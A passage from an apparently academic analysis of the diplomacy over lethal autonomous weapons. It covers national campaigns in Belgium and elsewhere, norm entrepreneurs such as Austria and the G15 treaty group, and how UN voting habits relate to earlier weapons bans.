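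The automatic defence system was the least popular use everywhere, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. In 2018, 72 per cent of Germans opposed autonomous weapons. The two survey questions differ too much to establish whether Germans changed their minds. The 2026 question described a defensive system attacking enemy units on a battlefield, which most people would find easier to accept than a weapon of unspecified purpose that picks its own targets.

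People who thought AI was good for society were much more favourable to its military use, as were people more willing to use force, though to a lesser degree. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to the average rating of the six uses. It predicted opposition to the automatic defence system, but only about a quarter as strongly as belief in AI's benefits predicted support. Campaigners therefore have public sympathy on machines that kill without supervision, but they cannot assume it extends to targeting software or surveillance.

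In a survey of nine places, about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. If public opinion differs this little between countries, it is unlikely to explain why their governments differ so much. However, the survey did not cover Turkey, India or Israel, and it did not ask about a treaty.

### Belgium

Belgium is the best-documented case of domestic pressure. It began on 12 December 2016 with *Proposition de résolution relative à l'interdiction de la recherche, la production*, in which two Green members of parliament, Hellings and De Vriendt (2016), proposed a ban on researching, making, trading and using fully autonomous weapons. The CCW parties decided to set up the GGE that same month.

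When the defence committee took up the proposal in May 2017, De Vriendt cited the international campaign and an Ipsos poll in which 63 per cent of Belgians opposed the weapons. Eighty-eight scientists added their support in an open letter warning of an arms race, according to The Brussels Times' *Scientists call for prohibition of “killer robots” in open letter*. The Dutch peace organisation PAX spoke at a committee hearing in December. Peter Buysrogge of the N-VA, a Flemish nationalist party then in government, had reservations about the proposal but credited it with putting the subject on the political agenda.

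The governing parties then replaced the Greens' text with a weaker one. Buysrogge argued that the hearing had shown the original was flawed because it ruled out research and development. The committee adopted the new text in July 2018 by 9 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions (Vandenput and Thiery 2018, *visant à interdire l'utilisation, par la Défense belge, de robots tueurs*). Hellings objected that a Belgian company could still develop the weapons and sell them to buyers other than the Belgian army. Supporters replied that the text also excluded military research and production, but its wording mentions neither.

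The full Belgian Chamber of Representatives passed its *Résolution visant à interdire l'utilisation, par la Défense belge, de robots tueurs* on 19 July 2018. The resolution asked the government to help define killer robots, work with like-minded countries for a worldwide ban on their use, make sure that Belgian forces never deployed them, and support civilian robotics. These were requests and did not have the force of law, although PAX, which had worked for the resolution with its Flemish partner, announced that parliament had "voted to ban killer robots".

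The resolution had little visible effect at first. Within months the defence ministry confirmed it was interested in an Estonian-led ground robot project. A Belgian general wanted the robot to carry soldiers' equipment but acknowledged that it might be armed, according to The Brussels Times' *Ministry of Defence interested in robot project*. An armed robot need not be autonomous, so the ministry's interest did not necessarily contradict the resolution.

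The Belgian government that took office in October 2020 included the Greens, and its coalition agreement promised an initiative towards rules on fully autonomous weapons. Belgium chaired the GGE in 2021, and fifteen organisations used the occasion to demand a ban in an open letter in Le Soir, *interdire les robots tueurs avant qu'il soit trop tard* (2021). A month later an article in Le Soir (2021) called the 2018 resolution a dead letter but expressed hope that the coalition agreement would change this. Article 36's *Leadership at the Belgian parliament on regulating autonomous weapons* records that the defence committee heard that November from PAX, the Belgian Red Cross, the defence ministry and a British campaign group. One of the two proposals before the committee would have committed Belgium to lead the negotiation of an international treaty.

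An attempt to add killer robots to Belgium's list of prohibited weapons by national law failed. A parliamentary committee approved the articles of a bill by the Flemish socialist Kris Verduyckt at first reading (Ponthier, 2024). The N-VA then asked for a second reading, which prevented a final vote before the 2024 election, according to The Brussels Times' *Commission rejects Groen proposal to ban 'killer robots'*. The Greens reintroduced the bill, and in March 2025 the committee rejected its main articles by 12 votes to 4.

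The debate over a national ban in Belgium shows why it lost. *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* (Ponthier, 2025) quotes Theo Francken of the N-VA, who became defence minister in February 2025, as arguing that Ukraine needed autonomous weapons to win its war and that the Belgian arms maker FN Herstal was working on them. Ponthier, who belongs to the far-right Vlaams Belang, called a unilateral ban naive. Even the Christian Democrats, who opposed machines that kill people without human intervention, said that Belgium must not put itself in a weaker position than its enemies. But they also said that Belgium should lead the effort for a worldwide ban, which the Flemish socialists wanted too.

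Belgian diplomats, meanwhile, became more active abroad. The foreign ministry says it has co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. Belgium was one of the five states that submitted the November 2025 paper on behalf of the 44. On 14 October 2026, a month before the conference paper of 13 November, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Belgium and six other states had formally proposed negotiations on a protocol.

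Belgian policy moved after the pressure, but eight years passed between the resolution and the protocol proposal. During that time Belgium had several governments and chaired the GGE, and the talks produced a draft. The foreign ministry had also submitted a paper on defining the weapons in 2017, before parliament acted. The GGE's creation may well have prompted both the ministry and the Greens to act.

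The campaigners' clearest achievement was putting autonomous weapons on parliament's agenda, as even Buysrogge recognised. They plausibly influenced the protocol proposal too, because the 2018 resolution asked for an international ban and two parties repeated that aim while declining to bind Belgium alone. But no public document shows that the foreign ministry acted because of the resolution. The ministry also had to work with others in government who wanted to keep some freedom. Belgium's negotiating team includes an air force officer, Naessens, who describes the country's aims as human oversight, international regulation and "technological sovereignty" (Naessens 2025).

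### Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand

German campaigners won early promises in the coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018, which both committed the government to work towards a ban on weapons outside human control. Foreign minister Heiko Maas called for a ban in September 2018. Yet German officials did not support treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, and joined France in proposing a non-binding political declaration. Finland's government made a similar promise in 2019 but did not support a treaty at the time either. Parties risk little by making such a pledge if nobody has defined the weapons or set a deadline.

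Germany backed binding rules by 2024. The coalition formed in 2021, which included the Greens, had again promised to work for an international ban. By 2024 the CCW parties had also given the GGE its mandate to write elements, and France had come to support a two-tier treaty. Since Germany's narrow definition of autonomous weapons excludes its air defences, supporting a treaty required less of it than the campaigners wanted. Pressure at home may have led successive governments to repeat the promise, but for about a decade it did not get officials to act on it.

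During the 2018 committee debate, Hellings cited Germany's new coalition agreement as a reason for Belgium to adopt a national ban. Campaigners can therefore use a promise made in one country to get a similar one in another, even if the first government has done little to keep it.

PAX is based in the Netherlands, so a strong campaign should have had a good chance of influencing the government there. The Dutch government was not seeking new law in 2019 but later came to favour a two-tier treaty. Campaigning may explain this change, but so may official advice. In 2015 two committees that advise the government on foreign affairs and international law rejected a moratorium as unfeasible, but in 2021 they recommended regulation. Campaigners may have influenced the committees, and so affected government policy indirectly.

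The Netherlands did not sign the November 2025 paper or join the seven sponsors of the protocol proposal. This is only weak evidence that campaigners failed, because the Dutch had reason to look impartial while they chaired the GGE. If another country takes the chair in 2027, the Dutch delegation's proposals will be better evidence of whether they did.

New Zealand's policy changed more abruptly. The country was not on the 2020 list of states calling for a ban, but in November 2021 its disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, announced that it would seek new international law to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. A national branch of the campaign had been asking for a ban since 2013, whereas Twyford had become minister only a year before the announcement, after Labour won a parliamentary majority. His appointment therefore explains the timing better than the campaign does. The policy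 continued after Labour's defeat in 2023, and New Zealand signed the November 2025 paper and co-sponsored the protocol proposal under a government led by the National Party.

Neither poll covered New Zealand, so public opinion cannot be shown to have mattered there. Campaigners do have unusual access to the government, because the country's 1987 anti-nuclear law set up a public committee to advise it on disarmament. That access may have helped the campaign, but the law also shows that New Zealand was receptive to disarmament long before anyone campaigned against autonomous weapons.

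### Whether campaigners choose receptive countries

Campaigners have limited money and good reason to spend it where they expect to win, so their presence in a country may be a result of its position rather than a cause. Belgium is an obvious choice because, according to PAX, it was the first country to ban both landmines and cluster munitions. The ten countries in the YouGov poll were also promising targets, since Human Rights Watch noted that their governments all already agreed that human control over the use of force was important.

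The poll allows a rough check on the effect of campaigning, because it covered some countries but not other, similar ones. Of the fourteen EU members that joined before 2004, seven were polled, and six of those signed the November 2025 paper (all but the Netherlands). Six of the seven that were not polled also signed (all but Greece), so polled countries were no more likely to sign. This is only a small test, since the coalition also worked in many countries without commissioning polls, and Austria already wanted a treaty.

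Between the two polls, the campaign grew from 88 organisations in 50 countries to 130 in 60, but the number of states calling for a ban rose only from 28 to 30. Campaigners also targeted the European Parliament, which called for an international ban on 5 July 2018, the day after the Belgian committee's vote, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*. National parliaments may therefore have been responding partly to a wider European effort, much of it by Green parties.

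Campaigners also work in countries where they are less welcome. The Belgian scientists' letter followed similar ones in Canada and Australia, but the three governments took different positions. Australia's foreign minister called a ban premature in March 2018, and Australia has remained sceptical of new law. Canada dropped its early interest in a ban, while Belgium eventually sponsored a protocol. Scientists' support alone was therefore not enough, and the difference probably lay in what each government already wanted or felt free to do. Like Australia and Canada, Belgium, a NATO member, plans to fight alongside American forces using compatible systems, so its long record of banning weapons is the more likely reason campaigners got further there.

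## Norm entrepreneurship

Belgium took eight years to go from a parliamentary resolution to a proposal for a protocol. By then a few other states, including Austria, Costa Rica and the Philippines, had spent years writing texts and asking others to sign them. Political scientists use the term "norm entrepreneur" for an actor that tries to persuade others to accept a new standard of behaviour.

### How a norm spreads

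The standard account is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for a particular kind of actor, such as the rule that armies do not attack medics. It divides a norm's life into three stages. First, entrepreneurs persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. They need a way of describing the problem that makes an accepted practice look wrong, and a platform, such as a campaign group or a UN body, from which to promote the norm. In the second stage, called a cascade, many more governments follow because they want to conform, to look legitimate abroad or to think well of themselves. In the third, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

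A tipping point separates the first two stages. Finnemore and Sikkink found that it rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Between 1848 and 1930, twenty countries gave women the vote, about a third of the total at the time, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. About 60 states supported the ban on landmines in May 1997, and 124 did by that December. It also matters which states adopt the norm, because some are "critical", meaning that the norm would fail in its purpose without them. For landmines, these were the states that produced them, such as Britain and France.

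In late 2021, Stop Killer Robots (2021) counted 68 states calling for a legal instrument on autonomous weapons, just over a third of the UN's 193 members. *Code and Conflict* (Minor, 2025) put the number at over 120, using the campaign's own monitor. That is more than the 98 counted at the review conference, probably because the monitor includes states outside the CCW. Support has grown a great deal since 2021, but there is still no treaty.

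One reason may be that calling for a treaty is easier than adopting a norm. A country can ask for negotiations without having changed anything itself, whereas giving women the vote meant changing its own law. The other likely reason is that some critical states are missing, above all the United States and Russia. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the effect of their opposition on the last night of the November conference. A clear majority had backed negotiating a protocol by 2028. These states gave up the word "protocol", then any presumption that the result would be binding, but Russia still refused to accept "negotiate".

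A norm can spread without a treaty. No international rule required votes for women when most countries introduced them. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking instead at whether governments feel they have to justify themselves, as the United States did when it explained why it still needed landmines in Korea. By that measure, the idea that people should stay in control of weapons has spread quite far, since even Russia accepted the elements of September 2026. But Russia also wants each state to choose its own form of control, so the version everybody has accepted is not very demanding.

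### Leading and agreeing

A state can support a norm by voting for it or signing a statement written by others, but it leads when it tries to change what other governments do. Outside observers can see a state leading when it writes text for others to support, hosts conferences, or recruits other governments.

Sponsor lists, conference summaries and signatory counts can all be misleading evidence that one state persuaded others. The UN General Assembly record of the 2023 draft resolution lists Austria first among 27 sponsors, but the list is alphabetical. A host can write a conference summary that makes its guests sound more united than they were. A list of signatories may grow because governments that already agreed got permission to sign. Good evidence of persuasion would be a government that changed its mind after another one approached it, but diplomats rarely describe such conversations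 in public.

It is also unclear whether states are the entrepreneurs at all. Finnemore and Sikkink mostly use the word for people and organisations, such as Henry Dunant, the Swiss businessman who co-founded the Red Cross. They call the first governments that entrepreneurs persuade "norm leaders". The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group, so on a strict reading Article 36 was the entrepreneur and Austria a norm leader. Later writers apply the term "entrepreneur" to states as well, which is reasonable as long as the state does some persuading of its own.

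### Bode's study of developing countries

Most research on norm entrepreneurs has studied Western democracies, especially Scandinavian ones, and has treated developing countries as the audience. Bode (2019), in *Norm-making and the Global South*, argued that developing countries were making the norm on autonomous weapons. They used the CCW as their platform and worked closely with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, much as Norway and Canada had worked with campaigners on earlier weapons.

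Bode counted 74 states that made a statement or submitted a working paper at the seven CCW meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and early 2019. Of these, 39 were from the Global South, defined as countries eligible for development aid. The number of Southern contributors doubled between 2014 and 2018. The number of ban supporters who spoke rose from five to 18 over the same period, and nearly all of the 28 states then backing a ban were Southern. Bode also observed two GGE meetings, in November 2017 and August 2018, and interviewed two experts.

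The figures show that developing countries took part, which is unusual in disarmament talks, but they are weaker evidence that these countries led. At the time, 72 of the 125 CCW parties were Southern by Bode's definition, so 54 per cent of Southern parties contributed, against 66 per cent of the others. The increase in ban supporters may also include states that were already speaking and later supported a ban. Brazil and Mexico both raised legal or humanitarian concerns in 2014, but Mexico first called for a ban in 2016 and Brazil in 2017.

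The interviews took place in April 2017, before the GGE had met. They help show that developing countries initially tended to see the subject as science fiction and doubted that talks would restrain powerful states, but the interviews cannot explain why so many of these countries later became active. A count of speeches also does not show whether the speeches changed anyone's position.

Events since 2019 partly support Bode's argument. Developing countries wrote the first full draft of a protocol, but Northern governments have also done a large share of the work. The CCW paper of November 2025 in favour of negotiations stated the position of 44 states, about half of them developing countries, but four of the five that submitted it were European (Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland), and the fifth was Brazil. In 2026, seven states proposed a protocol within a year, and three of them were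 Southern (Brazil, Mexico and Panama). It would now be more accurate to say that both Northern and Southern states are making the norm, which was not true of most earlier weapons treaties.

### The cross-regional treaty group

The clearest case of developing countries leading is the group that Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines began in 2020. *Strained missions* (Bhila 2024) traces it to frustration with the existing blocs. The Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group could announce a shared political view, but they were too large and too divided to write law. A diplomat told Bhila that the state chairing such a bloc usually reuses the previous statement with a few changes. The new group was small and drawn from different regions, and its members joined because they already agreed on the main point.

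| Date | Occasion | States taking part |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First joint positions | 3: Costa Rica, Panama, Philippines |
| 2021 | First working paper, as the G10 | 10: Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Palestine, Peru, Sierra Leone and Uruguay join |
| August 2022 | Draft Protocol VI | 11: Guatemala, Kazakhstan and Nigeria join; Palestine and Peru do not sign |
| By January 2024 | The group is known as the G15 | 15: Palestine and Peru, with Colombia and the Dominican Republic as new members |
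| 2024 | Joint submission to the UN Secretary-General | 14: Chile signs; Argentina and Uruguay do not |
| November 2025 | Paper for 44 states in favour of negotiations | 13 of the 15: all but Argentina and the Philippines |

The name G15 was in use by November 2023, when Reaching Critical Will reported a statement by the group in Geneva.

The group's *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed that the GGE first record the points on which delegations already agreed, such as the importance of human responsibility and the unlawfulness of weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The GGE would then develop these points in a report and finally recommend negotiations. This was a sensible way to persuade reluctant governments because it started from things they had already said. The roadmap also stated that negotiators did not need an exact technical definition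 before they began, which would have removed one of the usual reasons for delay.

The draft treaty followed that July. *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022) lists eight sponsors as of 25 July, when the GGE met. The Philippine News Agency reported ten that week, and the official version dated 9 August lists eleven. So the sponsors kept recruiting after they had submitted the text.

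*Draft Protocol VI* (2022), as the United Nations published it, has seven articles. It defines meaningful human control as the level of human judgement and intervention needed to keep people responsible for decisions about force. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a weapon. States would have to keep this control over any weapon with autonomous functions, review new weapons for legality, avoid data that reinforces gender or racial bias, keep a register of their systems and report every year. There would be an annual conference but no inspections.

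Read literally, the prohibition applies only to weapons that meet two conditions: their autonomous functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control, and their use does not comply with humanitarian law or the dictates of public conscience. The separate duty to keep human control probably closes most of the gap this leaves, but a lawyer for a reluctant government could argue that a weapon meeting only one condition is allowed. The draft also contains no ban on weapons that target people, which Stop Killer Robots was asking for at the same meeting, so the sponsors were not simply passing on the campaign's demands.

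Other clauses serve the sponsors' own interests. One protects every state's access to peaceful uses of artificial intelligence, a standard concern of developing countries. A footnote states that the article on enforcing the protocol in territory a state controls does not affect territorial disputes. Argentina and the Philippines both have such disputes.

Bhila claims that the draft protocol obliged the big powers to start presenting their own contributions as "draft articles", in the form of law, instead of as more informal papers. The order of events is consistent with this. Reaching Critical Will's document list for 2022 includes a paper by the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea titled "Principles and Good Practices". The revised version of their joint draft articles, with Poland as an additional author, is dated 13 March 2023 (United Nations 2023), about eight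 months after the draft protocol.

But Bhila's only direct evidence is one diplomat's description of the draft articles as "the American way of extending their hand". That suggests a gesture of compromise, but does not establish that the group's text prompted it. Another plausible reason for the change of form is the GGE's mandate for 2022, under which delegations had to take into account "the example of existing protocols within the Convention". That gave all of them a reason to write something that looked like a protocol. The substance changed much less than the form, since the draft articles mostly applied existing law. It seems safe to say only that the group made it harder for the Americans and their partners to arrive with just a list of good practices. If this was persuasion, it did not last, and by 2026 Washington was again asking for a non-binding document.

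The group has a mixed record of keeping its members. Thirteen of the fifteen supported negotiations in the November 2025 paper, a good result for an informal arrangement, but the Philippines, one of the three founders, is not among the 44 states listed there. Argentina co-wrote Draft Protocol VI in 2022, but three years later, under a new government, it voted against a paragraph that only mentioned future negotiations.

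### Austria

Austria was pressing for a treaty before the group existed. In August 2018 it joined Brazil and Chile in proposing that the CCW parties negotiate a binding instrument to keep meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons (selecting and attacking targets). The parties did not agree. This first formal plan for negotiations also matters for Bode's argument, because one of the three states proposing it was a rich European country.

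In 2021 Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, publicly called for new international law. The next year Austria joined most of the treaty group and several other European states in a working paper with 23 sponsors (United Nations 2022). In 2026 seven states proposed a protocol within a year, and all of them except Brazil had sponsored that paper. Sponsoring it predicted later leadership much better than having called for a ban by 2020.

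Austria's most important decision was to take the subject to the General Assembly, where it led the first resolution in 2023 and those that followed. The 2023 resolution asked for governments' views, and a foreign ministry that receives such a request has to decide what it thinks or choose not to answer. For a state trying to recruit others, this is an easy way to get dozens of governments to consider the subject. The treaty group also responded, with a joint submission that the contents page of the resulting United Nations report lists under fourteen names.

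Vienna then hosted a conference in spring 2024. The *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, describes it as the first global conference on autonomous weapons and places it at the end of a series that included meetings in Manila in December 2023 and in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. According to the Austrian chair's summary, the conference affirmed a "strong commitment to work with urgency" towards a legal instrument. Governments did not negotiate that wording line by line, so it is better evidence of what Austria wanted to be able to quote afterwards than of what its guests had agreed to.

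Sponsorship of Austria's resolutions is an imperfect measure of how many governments it has persuaded. Ten of the 27 sponsors in 2023 were NATO members, including Germany, Italy and Norway, and by 2025 only Belgium remained of the ten. American opposition that year may have been one reason. But seven of the nine that dropped out (all but Croatia and the Netherlands) put their names to the paper in favour of negotiations in Geneva that same month, so they had not turned against a treaty. They may have preferred to support one in the CCW, where the major powers sit, or seen less need to sponsor a resolution that was going to pass anyway.

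Western European governments moved towards Austria's position. In July 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons, but did not insist on a treaty. Three years later six of the seven said they were ready to negotiate. Austria had been asking for this all along, but so had the treaty group, the ICRC and campaigners in most of those countries, and the public record does not show how much influence each had.

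### The Netherlands, South Korea and voluntary norms

A government can work just as hard for a norm it does not want to make binding. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024. About sixty states endorsed the non-binding document from each summit. The two governments have also sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI. They appear to be norm entrepreneurs, since they wrote texts, hosted conferences and recruited supporters.

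Their subject also includes software that recommends targets, plans supplies or analyses intelligence, most of which would fall outside a protocol on autonomous weapons. The two hosts also differ on the protocol. The Dutch government favours a two-tier treaty and sponsored Austria's resolution in 2023, while South Korea is wary of binding law. So a government that promotes voluntary rules for military AI in general may or may not support a treaty on autonomous weapons.

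Supporters of voluntary norms argue that they can attract states that would refuse a treaty. At first they did, as both the United States and China endorsed the document from The Hague. China did not endorse the one from Seoul, and when Spain hosted the third summit in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending supported its declaration, with neither the United States nor China among them. The failure to keep their support even without a treaty counts against the view that legal form is the main obstacle.

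The Dutch have had a separate role as chair of the GGE, through Robert in den Bosch. Minor credits the rolling text with showing where states agreed and disagreed, and with moving them towards something like a set of rules. A chair who does this well influences the result a great deal. But a chair has to look impartial, so in den Bosch's work is poor evidence of what the Dutch government wanted.

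### Why these states and not others

Norm entrepreneurship describes what leading states do, but it does not yet explain why Austria leads and Denmark, for example, does not. Calling Austria a norm entrepreneur cannot explain its leadership if that leadership is the only evidence for the label. Finnemore and Sikkink offer empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea as motives, but they were thinking mainly of individuals, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a foreign ministry acts on any of these. An explanation would have to identify a cause that analysts can observe before a state starts to lead.

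Some states may lead because they rely on international law for their security. Bhila argues that this is why Costa Rica, which has no army, is so active, and he points to Panama and the Holy See as other active states without armies. But around twenty UN members have no army, and most of them have done little on autonomous weapons beyond voting. Thirteen of the fifteen members of the treaty group do have armies, and several of these, such as those of Colombia, Nigeria and the Philippines, have fought insurgents for decades. Almost every small state would be safer if strong states obeyed the law, so reliance on law cannot explain why only a few of them lead.

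Reputation better explains which states lead. Bhila observes that the most active developing countries already have a long-standing image in international law to protect. A government known for disarmament gets invitations, attention and goodwill that its size would not otherwise bring, and it would lose some of that by staying silent about a new weapon. If so, states that organised earlier weapons treaties should be leading now. Of the seven states that proposed a protocol within a year, all but Panama had belonged to the small core groups behind the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons. Austria and Mexico had belonged to all three.

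Canada and Norway are important exceptions. Canada organised the landmine treaty and Norway the one on cluster munitions, yet Canada now doubts that a new treaty is needed, and Norway did not join the seven. Both are in NATO, so a good record may lead to leadership only when a state's alliance does not discourage it. Belgium, also in NATO, shows that alliance membership is not always decisive. It is also unclear whether reputation explains the behaviour of a state with a record like Austria's. Such a record also brings experienced staff, contacts in other ministries and officials who believe in the work, and any of these could produce the same behaviour.

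Individual diplomats may matter more than either theory allows. One of Bhila's interviewees said the Palestinian delegation was a single woman, and that the American delegation took her arguments seriously enough to discuss them with her privately. Bhila attributes much of the treaty group's success to a handful of people who knew the subject well. Alexander Kmentt, who ran the disarmament department of Austria's foreign ministry at the time of the 2024 Vienna conference, had earlier been one of the main diplomats behind the nuclear ban treaty.

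Diplomats usually change posts every few years, so if individuals were the main cause, a country's activity should fade when they leave. Austria has pressed for a treaty since 2018 under several foreign ministers, which does not fit this pattern. The treaty group is harder to judge because its membership has changed from one paper to the next. Bhila's evidence leans towards individuals as the explanation, because the ten diplomats he interviewed were each the only person covering disarmament for their country in Geneva and were likely to notice how much depends on one person. They were equally aware of their limits. An African diplomat in New York who raised gender inequality in disarmament received a stern warning from the capital for introducing ideas nobody had discussed.

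A capable diplomat therefore seems to need a government that is sympathetic or at least not paying attention, and a record in disarmament makes sympathy more likely. This explanation would have identified Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand in advance as likely leaders, but would probably have missed Panama and Sierra Leone.

The next few years may provide a harder test of whether reputation drives these states. Minor predicted in 2025 that the CCW would not agree to negotiate a treaty, and so far she has been right. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. Canada did this for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions, by inviting willing governments to negotiate outside the convention. A government that did the same for autonomous weapons would have to pay for the conferences and accept complaints from friendly governments that want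 to stay in the CCW. According to Løvold, only about a dozen states supported even the one-year deadline in November, so the host could not count on many others joining at the start. If reputation is the motive, the most likely host should be one of the states that helped to organise the cluster munitions treaty.

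## Habitual voting on disarmament

Only a handful of governments have worked hard enough on autonomous weapons to count as norm entrepreneurs. Most of the rest have voted yes in New York and done little else. They may have no particular view of these weapons and vote as they do on any disarmament text. If so, threats, alliances and campaigners help explain the positions of a few dozen states, and the other yes votes need no explanation specific to autonomous weapons.

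A vote is habitual if the state would have cast it whatever weapon the text was about. If habit explains states' positions on autonomous weapons, those positions should match their records on earlier weapons, and the governments that voted differently from their usual allies before should be the ones that do so now. Opposite positions among states with the same record would count against this explanation, as would frequent changes of vote.

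### Voting without a view

In *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, Heraty and Kilby describe how a state can vote without having a view. The paper is an unfinished draft that draws on more than a million individual votes. A country with little at stake may follow a bloc whose other members care more about the issue. Some delegates have no instructions, and small missions skip votes they have no time for. On 24 December 2024, the General Assembly took 66 decisions in two and a quarter hours, 38 of them by roll call. Belgium and Finland abstained on one paragraph about the effects of nuclear war, then told the UN Secretariat that they had meant to vote yes.

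Large majorities are also normal. In 2017 the First Committee passed a text on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East, a much more divisive subject, by 150 votes to 4 with 19 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. In votes since 1946 on resolutions that split the Assembly, Mexico voted yes 92.6 per cent of the time, Indonesia 91.4, Brazil 87.5 and India 82.6, according to *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026). A Mexican yes on autonomous weapons is therefore almost no evidence of Mexico's view of them. India's no in 2023 is more informative because India usually votes yes.

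Heraty and Kilby cite research showing that poor and aid-dependent states are more likely than others to change their vote when the same resolution comes up again. The habit explanation would lead us to expect the opposite, because these states have the least capacity to study each text.

### Estimating a state's general outlook

Political scientists have a standard way to estimate a state's outlook from its votes. The obvious method is to count how often two states agree, but states that vote yes to nearly everything then look alike even if they disagree on everything important. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, instead place each state at a point on a line, its "ideal point", which reflects its position towards the US-led liberal order. Leaving out changes over time, the model is

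$$Z_{iv} = \beta_v\theta_i + \varepsilon_{iv}$$

Z is state *i*'s inclination to support resolution *v*. θ is the state's position, with higher values closer to the United States, and β measures how sharply the resolution separates the two ends of the line. The last term is random noise. The state votes yes if Z is above an upper threshold, votes no if Z is below a lower one, and abstains if Z is in between. Each resolution has its own thresholds.

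Suppose one state is at −1 and another at +1. On a popular resolution with a β of 0.1 and a threshold for yes of −2, the first state votes yes with a probability of 97 per cent and the second with 98 per cent, so a yes does not help to tell them apart. On another resolution with a β of −1.5 and a threshold of 0, the probabilities are 93 and 7 per cent, so a yes is strong evidence that the state is at −1. The method estimates the positions, βs and thresholds together from thousands of votes. Bailey and colleagues also use the content of resolutions to make positions comparable from year to year.

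The model fits the 2025 vote on autonomous weapons poorly. The United States and Israel voted no, and so did Belarus, North Korea and Russia, which usually vote very differently from them. Most states between the two groups voted yes. In this model the probability of a yes can only rise or only fall along the line, so it cannot be high in the middle and low at both ends. The resolution's β would probably be close to zero. A state's general outlook would then hardly help to predict its vote, so any habit must be specific to disarmament.

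Voting records also leave out the many resolutions that the Assembly adopts without a vote. *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* (2022) estimates states' positions from sponsorship instead. Sponsorship is a better guide to what governments care about because it takes more initiative than voting, but it is less informative about states that sponsor little, which are the most likely to vote from habit.

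### Two earlier weapons treaties

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch (2017) reported that only the Netherlands voted against and only Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states and most of their allies stayed away. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, had 112 parties at the end of 2025.

The table compares these records with three measures of a state's position on autonomous weapons. The first is Human Rights Watch's 2020 list of states that had called for a ban. The second is the list of states that supported the November 2025 CCW paper and so said they were ready to negotiate. The third is the list of states that Automated Decision Research classed as opposed, as given in *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026). The table covers the 188 UN members outside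 the great powers, so it leaves out the Holy See and Palestine.

| Earlier record | States | Called for a ban by 2020 | Ready to negotiate, 2025 | Opposed, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the nuclear ban | 120 | 25 (21%) | 25 (21%) | 0 |
| Did not vote for it | 68 | 2 (3%) | 17 (25%) | 9 (13%) |
| In the cluster munitions treaty | 106 | 16 (15%) | 35 (33%) | 2 (2%) |
| Not in it | 82 | 11 (13%) | 7 (9%) | 7 (9%) |

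None of the nine opponents had voted for the nuclear ban. The list is probably incomplete, since it omits Turkey, which told the GGE in 2024 that it did not support new law. Turkey did not vote for the nuclear ban either, so adding it would strengthen the pattern.

Nearly all the early calls for a ban came from states that had voted for the nuclear ban treaty, while membership of the cluster munitions treaty made almost no difference to whether a state called for one. By 2025, voting for the nuclear ban treaty no longer predicted readiness to negotiate, but parties to the cluster munitions treaty were about four times as likely to be ready as other states.

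The change came from Europe. Of the 17 states that were ready to negotiate but had not voted for the nuclear ban, all but Nauru and Pakistan belong to NATO. NATO's reliance on nuclear weapons had kept its members from voting for that ban, but most of them had accepted the ban on cluster munitions. The demands also differed. The 2025 paper asked for negotiations on "an instrument" without saying it had to be binding.

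Signing or joining the nuclear ban takes more commitment than voting for it, but predicts a state's readiness to negotiate little better than voting does. Of the 97 UN members that had signed or joined by September 2026, 24 (25 per cent) backed the 2025 paper, compared with 18 of the other 91 (20 per cent). Many of the 97 are small island states outside the CCW, so the real difference is probably somewhat larger.

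Fleck puts the number of states that support a binding instrument at 127. Since 101 states have signed or joined the nuclear ban, at least 26 of the supporters would have to come from outside it.

### States that break the pattern

Iran and Saudi Arabia voted for the nuclear ban but abstained on autonomous weapons in both 2023 and 2025. Neither has signed the nuclear treaty, so their votes for it committed them to nothing and let them criticise nuclear-armed states such as Israel. Both also have reason to want autonomous weapons, since Iran already builds large numbers of attack drones and Saudi Arabia can afford to buy them. Argentina voted for the nuclear ban too, but its position on autonomous weapons changed under Milei.

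Australia and Japan are the only two opponents that belong to the cluster munitions treaty, which has an exemption for joint operations with allies. Both may doubt that a protocol on autonomous weapons would contain the same exemption.

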